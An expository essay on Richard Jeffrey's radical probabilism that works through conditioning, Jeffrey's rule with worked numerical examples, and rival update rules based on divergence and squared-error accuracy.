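# Radical probabilism and updating on uncertain observations

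## Conditioning, and the demand that something be certain

Radical probabilism is a position on how a rational person should change beliefs held with more or less confidence. It is chiefly the work of Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002), an American philosopher and logician. On the standard Bayesian account, a person learns by becoming certain of an observation and then adjusting every other belief to it by a fixed rule, called conditioning. Jeffrey denied that learning requires certainty, and he thought a rational person could change beliefs in ways that no fixed rule covers. The dispute started with human perception and memory and has since spread to machine design, because machines also have to handle sensor readings that may be wrong.

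### Credences and their laws

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) explains credences in terms of prices. Someone whose credence is 1/10 that Mars once had life thinks one dollar is the right price for a ticket that pays ten dollars if it did and nothing otherwise. Jeffrey grants that nobody needs to have so exact an opinion about Mars. But the prices a person does have should be consistent with one another, and the laws of probability are the conditions for that consistency.

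The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the laws of probability in the form Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. No probability is below 0. A claim that must be true has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Credences that obey these laws are called coherent.

To show why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, Jeffrey imagines an election in which exactly three of the candidates are sages. However the vote goes, a ticket that pays a dollar if a sage wins is worth as much as three one-dollar tickets, one on each sage. If someone prices the single ticket differently from the bundle, a bookmaker can buy from them at the lower price, sell to them at the higher and keep the difference whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss in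 this way is called a Dutch book.

Two more notions complete the kit. A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is true as well:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above 0.

Many textbooks take this ratio as a definition. Jeffrey does not, because people readily judge that a coin would land heads with probability 1/2 if tossed, while having no opinion on whether anyone will toss it. For him, a conditional credence is the price of a bet on A that is called off, with a full refund, if B turns out false. On either reading, a conditional credence is an attitude the person has before learning whether B is true.

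Here is a small case, adapted from Jeffrey's book. Urn 1 holds three black balls and one white; urn 2 holds two of each. Somebody draws a ball out of sight, and urn 2 is twice as likely as urn 1 to be the source. The urns form a partition, with credences 1/3 and 2/3, so the probability of a black ball is

(1/3 × 3/4) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12.

Bayes' theorem turns the conditional probabilities round. It gives the probability of an urn, given the colour, from the probability of the colour, given the urn:

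P(urn 1 | black) = P(black | urn 1) × P(urn 1) / P(black) = (1/4) / (7/12) = 3/7.

The calculation is shorter with odds. The prior odds were 2:1 in favour of urn 2. A black ball is two-thirds as probable from urn 2 as from urn 1, so the likelihood ratio is 2/3. Multiplying 2 by 2/3 gives posterior odds of 4:3 in favour of urn 2.

Suppose an agent now sees that the ball is black. The obvious response is to raise the credence in urn 1 from 1/3 to 3/7. This is conditioning, in which an agent who learns E for certain replaces each credence P(A) with the old conditional credence P(A | E).

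### What the axioms leave open

This step is natural, but Bayes' theorem does not require it. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed this out in 1967, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. The theorem connects credences that a person holds at one time. Suppose that the observer, on seeing the black ball, announces credences of 9/10 for urn 1 and 1/10 for urn 2. Her new credences add up to 1, as her old ones did, and she has broken no axiom at either time. Faulting her requires a further principle that ties later credences to earlier ones, and Kolmogorov's axioms include none.

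Nor do bets like those on the sages supply it, since the bookmaker there trades on prices that the victim posts all at once. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, thinks that these classical arguments have more force than their critics allow, and he still concedes that they do not settle how to move from one coherent set of credences to another. (There are betting arguments that spread the bets over time; they bring assumptions of their own.)

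Some writers make the missing principle part of the definition of "Bayesian". The philosopher of science Clark Glymour, for example, defines a Bayesian as someone who updates by conditioning. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey replies that he is not a Bayesian in that sense, but he still claims the name because he judges actions by their expected utility under a person's own probabilities. The dispute over radical probabilism is therefore among Bayesians, and both sides accept that credences should be coherent at each moment.

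### Lewis's dictum and Jeffrey's reply

Conditioning on a claim raises a person's credence in it to 1. Further conditioning can never lower that credence, because a claim with probability 1 also has probability 1 given anything else the person thinks possible. So the rule is useful only to the extent that there are claims that deserve permanent certainty.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that "If anything is to be probable then something must be certain". His reason was that there would otherwise be a regress. A claim is probable on some evidence. If that evidence is itself only probable, it needs further evidence, and unless the series ends in something certain, nothing in it has any support. Lewis thought it ended in what experience presents, such as how things look at this moment, which he considered beyond doubt. The judgment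 that there is a table in the room goes beyond that because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* explains, it carries expectations about further experience, for instance that a hand reaching out would feel something hard. Those expectations are only likely.

John Maynard Keynes had also tied rational degrees of belief to what a person knows for certain. Frank Ramsey objected that one can think one perceives or remembers something without being sure, and that even this seems to give some ground for believing it. Jeffrey quotes this passage with approval. Hans Reichenbach argued directly against Lewis that probability never needs to rest on certainty.

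Jeffrey replied that it is "probabilities all the way down", with no certainties underneath. He is plainly right about the mathematics. The axioms require credence 1 only for claims that cannot be false, so a person can give every factual claim an intermediate credence and still be coherent. But one can object to his reply as an account of learning. If a credence changed for a good reason, then surely something definite changed it, and the objector can ask why the person should not condition on that.

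Jeffrey's best answer is a case from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener about to hear a recording of Shakespeare is sure that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and has a credence of about 0.5 in each. After she hears it, her credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Jeffrey does not deny that definite features of the sound justified the change, but he remarks that the senses are "not telegraph lines" that deliver sentences to condition on. The listener cannot describe those features in a sentence that she fully believes, and she would not recognise the sentence, which would be immensely long, if someone else wrote it out for her. She can state some things with certainty, such as that a man with a trained voice is reading verse, but these were to be expected from either actor.

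The example seems to me to establish a narrower claim than the slogan. It is a good argument that this listener cannot follow the rule of conditioning and is no worse a reasoner for it, but it leaves open whether someone with access to every detail of the sound would have had a sentence she was certain of to condition on. Jeffrey's followers have gone further. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005), in *Probability All The Way Up (Or No Probability At All)*, add that no probability ever turns into certainty unless the data logically exclude every alternative. Lewis worried that merely probable evidence could support nothing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* credits Jeffrey with showing how to do what Lewis thought impossible. He did so with an update formula, Jeffrey's rule, which adjusts the listener's other beliefs to fit a change such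 as the one from 0.5 to 0.9.

Jeffrey started out among philosophers who put great weight on observation. According to the biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he came to philosophy at Boston University through a book by the logical positivist Rudolf Carnap. He took a master's degree with Carnap at Chicago and a doctorate with Carl Hempel at Princeton, and he writes in *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae* that his view of probability grew out of those years. He set it out in chapter 11 of *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and again in the paper *Probable knowledge* (1968). He also wrote an introduction on radical probabilism for his essay collection *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992).

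### Five assumptions behind the standard view

Jeffrey's name for the view that he opposed was "dogmatic probabilism". Abram Demski, a researcher on AI alignment, takes it apart in *Radical Probabilism* (2020) and finds five assumptions:

1. Dynamic belief: a rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. Static rationality: at each time those beliefs are coherent.
3. Empiricism: only observations, meaning propositions that the agent learns, give reasons for changing beliefs.
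4. Dogmatism of perception: an observation, once learned, has probability 1.
5. Rigidity: learning an observation leaves the conditional probabilities given that observation as they were.

Write P for the old credences and Q for the new ones, and let E be the observation. The last two assumptions then yield conditioning in two lines, for any claim H:

Q(H) = Q(H | E), because Q(E) = 1 leaves no probability for cases in which E is false;

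Q(H | E) = P(H | E), by rigidity.

So Q(H) = P(H | E). According to empiricism, a rational agent changes its beliefs only in this way. Jeffrey points out that the converse also holds. If the new credences come from the old ones by conditioning on E, then E has credence 1 and the probabilities given E have not changed. Conditioning is therefore right exactly when both conditions hold.

Becoming certain of a proposition justifies conditioning on it only if rigidity also holds. If someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and sees plainly that it is a heart, she becomes certain that it is red. But conditioning on "red" would give "heart" a credence of 1/2, which is absurd, since she has just seen the heart. Rigidity fails here because her probability for a heart given a red card has gone from 1/2 to 1. The traditional advice was to condition on the total evidence, here "heart", and Jeffrey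 calls the rigidity condition the "ghost" of that requirement. In the case of the recording, this advice does not help, because the listener's probability for Gielgud given everything of which she has become certain has still gone from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

More generally, an update is rigid over a partition if, for each member that keeps a nonzero probability, the probabilities of all other claims given that member stay the same. No member has to reach credence 1.

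Radical probabilism keeps dynamic belief and static rationality. It drops empiricism, dogmatism of perception, and rigidity as general requirements, and Demski replaces them with a ban on credences that a bookmaker could exploit.

### Three claims that come apart

Dropping three assumptions at once makes it easy to run together three different claims.

The claim that no observation is certain has modest consequences on its own. Strictly, an agent that never reaches credence 1 never conditions. But as long as rigidity holds, an agent that rounds a credence of 0.999 in its observation up to 1 shifts no other credence by more than 0.001, and it may well prefer the simpler calculation. A radical probabilist need not even make the claim. Demski describes radical probabilism as a pure generalisation of the standard view, so it still allows agents to have credences of 0 and 1 if they want them.

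A second claim is that updates need not be conditioning. This can be true even when every observation is certain, because rigidity can fail, meaning that probabilities conditional on the evidence can change. Suppose a doctor is sure throughout that her patient has taken a drug. She reconsiders how well the drug works at the patient's age, and her probability of recovery given the drug falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The orthodox reply is that she must have learned some fact and should have conditioned on it. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that changes in conditional belief can be basic, that is, not always reducible to conditioning on factual information. He treats conditioning and its relatives as tools in an "art of judgment", useful where their conditions hold, but denies that they are valid rules of inference.

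The boldest claim is that updates need not come from observations at all. Demski gives the example of a person who thinks "I've been overconfident in similar situations" and lowers a credence without learning anything new about the question itself. Thinking longer about a hard problem can also change a credence. Even an agent with perfect sensors might change its mind in these ways.

The recording of Shakespeare supports only the claim about certainty, which Demski thinks matters least. In a dialogue he writes between Jeffrey and a defender of the standard view, the defender protests that nobody would give an artificial intelligence uncertain observations on purpose. Demski himself thinks Jeffrey's theory becomes well motivated once one considers agents that cannot foresee the results of their own computations and reach better conclusions by thinking for longer. He thinks the real break with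 the standard view is the loss of rigidity and empiricism. Without them, almost any single change of belief can be rational unless it raises a credence from 0, and any further constraint has to come from how credences at different times fit together.

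## A cloth seen by candlelight, and Jeffrey's rule

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey gives the example of someone inspecting a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose she is a merchant who hopes to sell the cloth tomorrow. Before she looks, her credences are 0.30 that it is green, 0.30 that it is blue and 0.40 that it is violet. The cloth looks green in the poor light, and her credences change to 0.70 for green, 0.25 for blue and 0.05 for violet. She is not certain of any colour, so she has no colour to condition on.

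Her credence in a sale has to change as well. She thinks that a green or a blue cloth would sell tomorrow with probability 0.4, and a violet one with probability 0.8. Before the look, her credence in a sale was therefore

(0.30 × 0.4) + (0.30 × 0.4) + (0.40 × 0.8) = 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.56.

Nothing she saw bears on how well each colour sells. So she keeps the three chances of sale and changes only the weights:

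(0.70 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 0.4) + (0.05 × 0.8) = 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.42.

Violet was the colour most likely to sell, and she has nearly ruled it out.

### Deriving the rule

For the general case, take a partition E1, …, En, old credences P and new credences Q. Jeffrey's rule gives the new credence in any claim A:

Q(A) = Q(E1) × P(A | E1) + … + Q(En) × P(A | En).

The formula follows from rigidity. Because exactly one member of the partition is true, the laws of probability require Q(A) to be the sum of the terms Q(Ei) × Q(A | Ei). Rigidity lets us replace the new Q(A | Ei) with the old P(A | Ei) in every term. Conversely, if the formula holds for every claim, it holds for "A and Ei". All the terms but one then vanish, leaving Q(A and Ei) = Q(Ei) × P(A | Ei), and dividing by Q(Ei) gives rigidity. So the formula is correct exactly when the update is rigid, which is all Jeffrey claims for it.

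Conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which one member of the partition gets probability 1. If the merchant had carried the cloth into daylight and become certain that it was green, every term but the green one would have been zero, leaving Q(sale) = P(sale | green) = 0.4. The rule cannot handle a colour to which she had earlier given credence 0, because calculating P(sale | that colour) would require dividing by zero.

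A person has to judge whether rigidity holds in her own case. For the recording of Shakespeare, Jeffrey tests it on the hypothesis that the reader, whoever he is, loved Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this likely if the reader is Olivier and unlikely if he is Gielgud, and hearing the voice changes neither opinion. Her credence in the hypothesis falls only because her credence that the reader is Gielgud has risen.

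### What the rule leaves open

Jeffrey's rule takes the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 as given. It doesn't determine whether the merchant should have assigned those probabilities or 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 after seeing the cloth by candlelight. According to Wagner (1992), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, the rule is justified entirely by two judgements that a person makes on her total evidence: that the members of the partition now have these probabilities, and that the probabilities conditional on them have not changed.

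Conditioning has a gap in the same place, since it does not tell anyone which proposition to become certain of. But when someone claims to have learned E, a critic can at least check whether E is true. No such check exists for a single credence of 0.70. Nor can a colleague simply borrow the number, because it reflects the merchant's earlier opinion as well as her look at the cloth. (Virtual evidence, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's alternative, is meant to separate the two.)

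In machine learning, the new probabilities sometimes come from a vote. Yu (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence*, trained image classifiers on pictures that several people had labelled, and took each label's share of the votes as its probability. Applying Jeffrey's rule strictly would mean training a separate network for every possible combination of labels across the pictures, then averaging their predictions, weighted by the votes. To reduce computation, Yu draws three sets of labels at random in proportion to the votes, trains a network on each and averages their predictions. On 2,688 photographs of scenes, whose annotators were right about 69% of the time, this method classified 70.7% correctly. A single network trained on the most popular label for each picture classified 64.1% correctly, and three such networks voting together 66.9%, so averaging accounts for only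 part of the gain. On another set of pictures, where the annotators nearly always agreed, accuracy hardly differed between methods. Yu acknowledges that the vote shares probably differ from the true distribution of labels. The merchant's 0.70 may also be wrong, and Jeffrey's rule would carry any error in it into the credence in a sale.

### Eight outcomes and four piles

The rule is most useful when a person has a good reason to expect rigidity. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) gives an example from surgery. A hospital is about to try a new operation on three patients. There are eight possible outcomes, from 000 to 111, where 1 is a success and 0 is a failure, and the doctors have a credence in each. Then a colleague tells them that another hospital has done the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. This report is relevant, but it does not correspond to any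 set of these eight outcomes, so the doctors cannot condition on it directly.

The doctors could reassess all eight credences from scratch, or they could pretend not to have heard the news, judge the joint probability of such a report and each outcome, and then condition on the report. Diaconis and Zabell think the second option is extremely hard psychologically, and point out that judging each joint probability is as much work as judging the new probability of the outcome directly. The doctors could also treat their three operations as a continuation of the other hospital's series of a hundred and apply standard formulas, but the two hospitals may have very different patients.

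Jeffrey's rule gives the doctors a shorter method if their old credences were exchangeable, meaning that an outcome's probability depends only on its number of successes and not on their order. The colleague's report contains no information about order, so the doctors may well want their new credences to be exchangeable too. If they are, the eight outcomes can be sorted into four groups, for zero, one, two and three successes. Given two successes, each of the outcomes 110, 101 and 011 has probability 1/3 both before and after the report. The same holds within the other groups, so the update is rigid over the four groups, and the doctors need only four new probabilities, one for each group.

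For example, suppose that the piles had probability 1/4 each and that the doctors now settle on 0.02, 0.12, 0.36 and 0.50. The first patient's chance of a successful operation rises from 1/2 to (0.12 × 1/3) + (0.36 × 2/3) + 0.50 = 0.78. Rigidity follows from a symmetry that the doctors can inspect, so they don't have to assume it.

In statistics, a summary of some data is sufficient if, once it is known, the remaining details are no help in telling which of several distributions the data came from. The number of successes is sufficient in this sense for the doctors' old and new credences, because the order of the results has the same probabilities under both. Diaconis and Zabell observe that Jeffrey's condition of rigidity is simply the demand for a sufficient partition, so that he and the statisticians had been studying the same thing. A standard theorem then gives a second version of his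 rule. For every outcome w in the member Ei,

Q(w) / P(w) = Q(Ei) / P(Ei).

The probabilities of all the outcomes inside one member grow or shrink by the same factor. The British mathematician William Whitworth used this reasoning in a textbook problem about a horse race, which Diaconis and Zabell quote from the 1901 edition. News about one of three horses cuts its chance of losing in the ratio 18 to 11, and Whitworth cuts the other two horses' chances of winning in the same ratio.

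By the theorem, the coarsest partition that works groups together all outcomes with the same ratio of new to old credence. For the cloth, the ratios are all different (7/3 for green, 5/6 for blue and 1/8 for violet), so the merchant needs all three colours. If the look had left green and blue equally probable, "violet" and "not violet" would have been enough.

Such a partition exists for any pair of old and new credences over the same finite list of possibilities, provided that no credence has risen from 0. This makes the formula look more powerful than it is. Jeffrey notes that the finest partition, with a single outcome in each member, always satisfies rigidity, and that using it amounts to starting from scratch. The merchant could assign almost any six new credences to the combinations of colour and sale and still obey the rule over those six. The judgement that rigidity holds over a partition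 as coarse as the three colours does constrain her.

### The closest distribution

Some philosophers have wanted to derive the rule without any such judgement. They propose that a person should change her credences no more than the new evidence requires. So among all the distributions that give the colours their new probabilities, she should adopt the one closest to her old credences. Diaconis and Zabell call this "mechanical updating", because it requires her opinion only about the partition.

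The idea needs a measure of closeness. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution Q from the old distribution P, which is the sum, over all outcomes w, of

Q(w) × ln(Q(w) / P(w)).

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. We can see why Jeffrey's rule minimises it by splitting it into two parts. The first part depends only on the old and new probabilities of the colours, which the evidence has fixed, so it is the same for every choice of Q. For the cloth it is about 0.444. The second part is the average, weighted by the new colour probabilities, of the divergences between the new and old chances of sale within each colour. This average is never negative, and it is 0 only if those chances have not changed, which is rigidity. So the unique closest distribution is Jeffrey's.

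Diaconis and Zabell prove the same for another standard measure, the Hellinger distance. For the variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, Jeffrey's distribution ties with others for closest. They conclude that for a single partition the rule is an uncontroversial form of mechanical updating.

The measures of closeness no longer agree when evidence fixes the probabilities of two partitions at once. Take two independent yes-or-no questions, so that each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4, and suppose that the probability of "yes" rises to 2/3 on both. Minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives two yeses a probability of 4/9, while minimising the variation distance gives 5/12. Anyone who wants to revise by choosing the closest new distribution therefore has to say first which measure is right. Diaconis and Zabell advise caution about the claim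 that minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only correct way to revise.

Jeffrey thinks that coherence and rigidity had already justified his rule, so he takes the result as evidence that these concepts of closeness are adequate, not as support for the rule. Wagner goes further and calls the agreement "simply a fluke". He extends Jeffrey's rule to evidence that sets only minimum values for the new probabilities, keeping a version of rigidity, and shows that the extended rule does not always give the closest distribution. When it does not, anyone who accepts that version of rigidity has to reject the demand for minimum divergence.

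### A rival rule from squared error

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from a different aim, that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. They measure inaccuracy by squared error, scoring the true outcome as 1 and the others as 0, then adding up the squared differences between these scores and the credences. Meteorologists know a version of this measure as the Brier score. A person who does not know which outcome is true can still calculate the inaccuracy she expects, using her own credences as weights.

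Leitgeb and Pettigrew derive much of the standard Bayesian view from this aim, proving that credences should be coherent and that someone who learns E for certain should condition on it. But when the evidence only gives new probabilities to a partition, the credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated with the old credences, don't come from Jeffrey's rule. They come from a rule that adds the same amount to the credence in each outcome within a member of the partition, whereas Jeffrey's rule multiplies those credences by the same factor. If the addition would make a credence negative, it is set to 0, and the rest of the change goes to the other outcomes in that member.

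This is because the expected squared error of the new credences, calculated from the old ones, equals the squared distance between the two plus a constant. The new credences with the lowest expected error are therefore the ones closest to the old credences in ordinary distance. When a fixed total must be added to several numbers, adding an equal share to each keeps that distance smallest.

For the merchant, the outcomes are the six combinations of colour and sale. The probability of green must rise by 0.40, so "green and sold" and "green and unsold" rise by 0.20 each. Blue must fall by 0.05, or 0.025 for each outcome. Violet must fall by 0.35. An equal split would take 0.175 from each violet outcome, but "violet and unsold" starts at only 0.08, so it falls to 0 and "violet and sold" falls to 0.05.

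| Outcome | Before | Jeffrey's rule | Squared-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, sold | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Green, unsold | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Blue, sold | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Blue, unsold | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.155 |
| Violet, sold | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Violet, unsold | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Any colour, sold** | **0.56** | **0.42** | **0.465** |

By the merchant's old credences, the expected squared error is about 0.958 for the squared-error rule and 0.965 for Jeffrey's, so the gain in accuracy is real but tiny. (It is tiny in Leitgeb and Pettigrew's own example too, about a stranger seen at a distance. They print 35/54, about 0.65, for their rule against 0.78 for Jeffrey's, but their sum actually comes to 42/54, which is about 0.778.)

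To get that gain, the merchant has to accept some odd opinions. After glimpsing a greenish cloth, she raises her probability that it will sell if it is green from 0.40 to about 0.46, and she becomes sure that it will sell if it is violet. Conditioning is also no longer a special case of the rule. If she used the rule to raise her probability of green to 1, her credence in a sale would be 0.47, although conditioning on green gives 0.40.

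Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept these consequences. They distinguish between ruling outcomes out, which calls for conditioning, and placing constraints on one's credences while every outcome remains possible. If a credence reaches 0 in the second way, their rule can raise it again. They count this as an advantage over Jeffrey's rule, under which a credence of 0 stays at 0.

They also do not say that Jeffrey's rule is always wrong in the cases where he would use it. If a person's constraints include rigidity, his rule is the only one that satisfies them. The merchant judged that she learned nothing from the candlelight about demand for each colour, so she may add rigidity and arrive at 0.42. Their own rule is for someone who has new credences in the colours and has made no such judgement.

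### Ghosts, elections and the logarithm

Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, argues that the squared-error rule is irrational and blames the way Leitgeb and Pettigrew measure inaccuracy. In his main example, a car is behind a door. You are about 95% sure that it is blue, and otherwise it is red. Your credence that ghosts exist is about 0.0005, and you consider this unrelated to the colour of cars. The door opens, the light is fairly good, and your credence that the car is red jumps to 0.99. Jeffrey's rule leaves your credence in ghosts unchanged, but the squared-error rule raises it to about 0.47.

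The arithmetic is the same as for the cloth. "Red and ghosts" started at about 0.000025 and "red and no ghosts" at 0.0495. The rule adds about 0.47 to each, which changes their ratio from nearly 1 to 2,000 to roughly 1 to 1.1. You end up with a credence of 0.99 that the car is red and are nearly agnostic about ghosts. If you had instead become certain that the car was red and conditioned, your credence in ghosts would have stayed at about 0.0005.

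In another of Levinstein's cases, which has less extreme numbers, you think the president is 43% likely to win re-election, but only 25% likely if unemployment rises. Your credence that unemployment will rise then goes from 20% to 98%. Jeffrey's rule lowers your credence that the president will win to about 25%, whereas the squared-error rule raises it to 44%.

Another difficulty is that the squared-error result depends on how finely the merchant divides the possibilities. Suppose she splits each sale into a morning sale and an afternoon sale, equally likely. Any gain in a colour's probability is shared equally among its outcomes, and two of those are now sales instead of one. Her credence in a sale is then about 0.523 instead of 0.465, although she has learned nothing new about the cloth or her customers. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.42 on either division.

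Levinstein does not think that adding rigidity as a constraint rescues squared error. If accuracy is what matters, he argues, a person should not give some of it up to preserve her old conditional credences. Rigidity should come out of the measure of accuracy, and with another measure it does. The logarithmic score sets the inaccuracy of a set of credences at minus the logarithm of the credence in the true outcome. Let x be the merchant's new credence in "green and sold", so that 0.70 − x is her credence in "green and unsold". The part of her expected inaccuracy that depends on x is

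−0.12 × ln(x) − 0.18 × ln(0.70 − x).

This is lowest where 0.12/x = 0.18/(0.70 − x), that is, at x = 0.28. The two green outcomes keep their old ratio of 2 to 3, as Jeffrey's rule requires, and the same calculation works for the other colours. (Minimising this expected score amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the old distribution from the new one, the reverse of the direction that Diaconis and Zabell used. The divergence is not symmetric, but for a single partition both directions lead to Jeffrey's rule.)

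A defender of squared error could keep it for judging credences at a single time and still change credences by Jeffrey's rule. Levinstein replies with the example of Alice, who does this and holds the old credences about the car and the ghosts. A scientist forces her to take one of two pills, one that gives her the credences produced by the squared-error rule and one that gives her those produced by Jeffrey's rule. She would choose the squared-error pill, because she expects its credences to be more accurate. Yet if a look at the car pushed her credence in red to 0.99, she would adopt the credences produced by Jeffrey's rule. Levinstein finds this combination hard to defend, but grants that his argument does not prove it irrational.

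His examples seem decisive against the squared-error rule. They are less damaging to squared error itself, because the rule follows from it only if a person should choose her new credences by their expected accuracy under her old ones. Levinstein acknowledges that this requirement is strange, since the evidence has just shown the old credences to be out of date, but he defends it on the grounds that good policies for weighing evidence will tend to behave as if they met it. Gallow gives up a different assumption in *Learning & Value Change*, where an experience changes how a person values accuracy and her credences change as a result. He argues that this account derives the usual Bayesian rules of learning from the pursuit of accuracy alone, which he thinks earlier accounts failed to do because they took norms of evidence for granted.

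## Monty Hall, and whether a certain observation lies behind every uncertain one

Defenders of conditioning grant that the merchant is unsure of the cloth's colour, but they say she is sure that she has just had an experience of a particular kind. If green cloth often produces that experience and violet cloth rarely does, conditioning on the experience will raise her credence in green to 0.70, and she needs no special rule for uncertain observations. The same defence covers second-hand reports. Someone who half trusts a telegram can be certain that it arrived, and can condition on its arrival without believing its contents.

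### From the cloth to the optic nerve

*Radical Probabilism* challenges this defence with an invented dialogue. The defender has seen a cloth in dim light and is 80% confident that it is red. The character Jeffrey asks him for one piece of information he is absolutely certain of. The defender offers the experience of looking at a cloth, but it may not have been a cloth. He then offers the experience of looking at whatever he was looking at, which is close to a tautology. Finally, he offers the fact that he had some experience. Even if he is certain of that, it would have been just as true if the cloth had been blue, so it cannot explain his 80% confidence that it was red.

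So the defender looks for something more detailed. He tries the photons that hit his retinas, but he has no detailed knowledge of those. He tries the individual rods and cones, but the retina processes their signals to sharpen contrast and colour before sending them to the brain. The optic nerve then adds noise, and the brain's first visual area reworks the signals before the rest of the brain has access to them. Jeffrey's character adds that if there were a perfectly sharp observation anywhere in the brain, the nerves carrying it onwards would soon make it only 99% or 90% certain.

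The difficulty with this retreat is that the defender needs a proposition that he becomes certain of and that is detailed enough to explain why he moved to 80% and not to 60%. The propositions he is certain of lack that detail, and the detailed ones are about cells he has never thought about. Diaconis and Zabell make a similar complaint about the recording of Shakespeare, calling the demand for a list of vocal features a "logician's parody" of what goes on in the listener's mind.

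The last steps of the retreat are weaker. A noisy nerve still delivers a definite pattern of impulses. The noise makes it uncertain what was happening in the retina, but it need not create any doubt about which pattern arrived. An engineer listening to a crackling telephone line can condition on the sounds she hears, allowing for the crackle when she judges how probable those sounds are given each possible message. Someone with full access to the nerve could do the same. The merchant has no such access, and she has no credences about patterns of impulses.

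The defender protests that all this describes human fallibility and not ideal rationality. Jeffrey's character answers that the theory covers uncertain observations whatever their source. That may be so, but the tour of the eye cannot establish it, since every step depends on how human vision happens to work. (Whether a machine has a cleaner boundary with its sensors is a separate question.)

Demski also describes a case that suits the defender better. A flatmate conditions flawlessly on low-level observations of which she is certain. You hear her main opinions but cannot follow every sensory stimulus, so to you her beliefs shift in ways that no formula accounts for. Demski calls this "Bayes-with-a-side-channel". As Demski reads him, Jeffrey accepts such shifts as rational without supposing that a hidden channel of certain observations lies behind them. Whether one could always suppose such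 a channel is a mathematical question.

### Rebuilding an update as conditioning

Diaconis and Zabell answered that question with a theorem. Let P be the old credences and Q the new ones. A larger space keeps every old outcome at its old probability but divides it into finer possibilities, so that it contains events about which P was silent. The change from P to Q can come from conditioning on an event in some larger space if and only if there is a fixed number B such that, for every outcome w,

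Q(w) ≤ B × P(w).

In other words, there has to be a limit on the factor by which any credence grows.

To prove one direction, suppose that conditioning on an event E produced Q. Then Q(w) is the probability of "w and E" divided by the probability of E. Since "w and E" is no more probable than w, Q(w) is at most P(w) divided by the probability of E, so we can take B to be 1 divided by the probability of E.

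For the other direction, we start from B and build the event. Split each outcome into a part where E happens and a part where it doesn't, with

P(E | w) = Q(w) / (B × P(w)).

The limit on growth ensures this is never above 1. The overall probability of E is 1/B, and conditioning on E turns each P(w) into Q(w).

For the candlelight numbers, green grew by the largest factor, 7/3, so we can take B = 7/3.

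| | Green | Blue | Violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before the look | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Credence after the look | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After divided by before | 7/3 | 5/6 | 1/8 |
| Probability of E given the colour | 1 | 0.357 | 0.054 |

The event E has probability 3/7, or about 0.429, before the look. Conditioning on it gives green 0.30 / 0.429 = 0.70, blue (0.30 × 0.357) / 0.429 = 0.25 and violet (0.40 × 0.054) / 0.429 = 0.05. If E is also equally probable for cloth of a given colour whether or not it will sell, the merchant's credence in a sale becomes 0.42, as it did under Jeffrey's rule. This independence condition takes the place of rigidity.

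With finitely many outcomes, a suitable B exists unless some credence has risen from 0, but with infinitely many it may not. Suppose the merchant is also unsure how many flaws the cloth has and sets no upper limit. In a geometric distribution, the probability of each number is a fixed fraction of the probability of the one before. In a Poisson distribution, that fraction shrinks towards 0, so the probabilities eventually fall much faster. Changing from Poisson to geometric credences therefore multiplies the probabilities of large numbers by factors that grow without limit, and no B is big enough. Diaconis and Zabell note that conditioning can always produce the opposite change. Jeffrey's rule can produce both changes, given a partition with infinitely many members. The defence of conditioning therefore has a narrow gap, though conditioning can still approximate the changes it cannot reproduce.

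### Evidence or bookkeeping

In *Bayes rules all*, Gyenis (2014) argues that learning can change which propositions a person has opinions about, as well as the probabilities she gives them. He concludes from a slightly generalised form of the theorem that, if she may add propositions, every use of Jeffrey's rule over a finite partition is also a case of conditioning. He makes the same claim for several rival update rules.

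In Gyenis's example, Alice's credence that it will rain falls from 2/3 to 1/2. She may have looked at the sky, read a barometer or heard a forecast on the radio. We can't tell which from the change alone, but Gyenis represents whatever prompted it as a proposition that she learned with certainty. On his account, Jeffrey's rule is a way of taking in "unspecified but certain evidence". For readers who dislike a growing list of propositions, he offers another version, in which the things that can change a person's beliefs outnumber the things she has beliefs about.

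E can be far less probable than 3/7, as any exact pattern of light on a retina would be. Any B above 7/3 also works, and raising it lowers all three conditional probabilities in proportion. If B is a billion times larger, E becomes extremely improbable, but the ratios stay at 1 : 0.357 : 0.054 and conditioning gives the same result.

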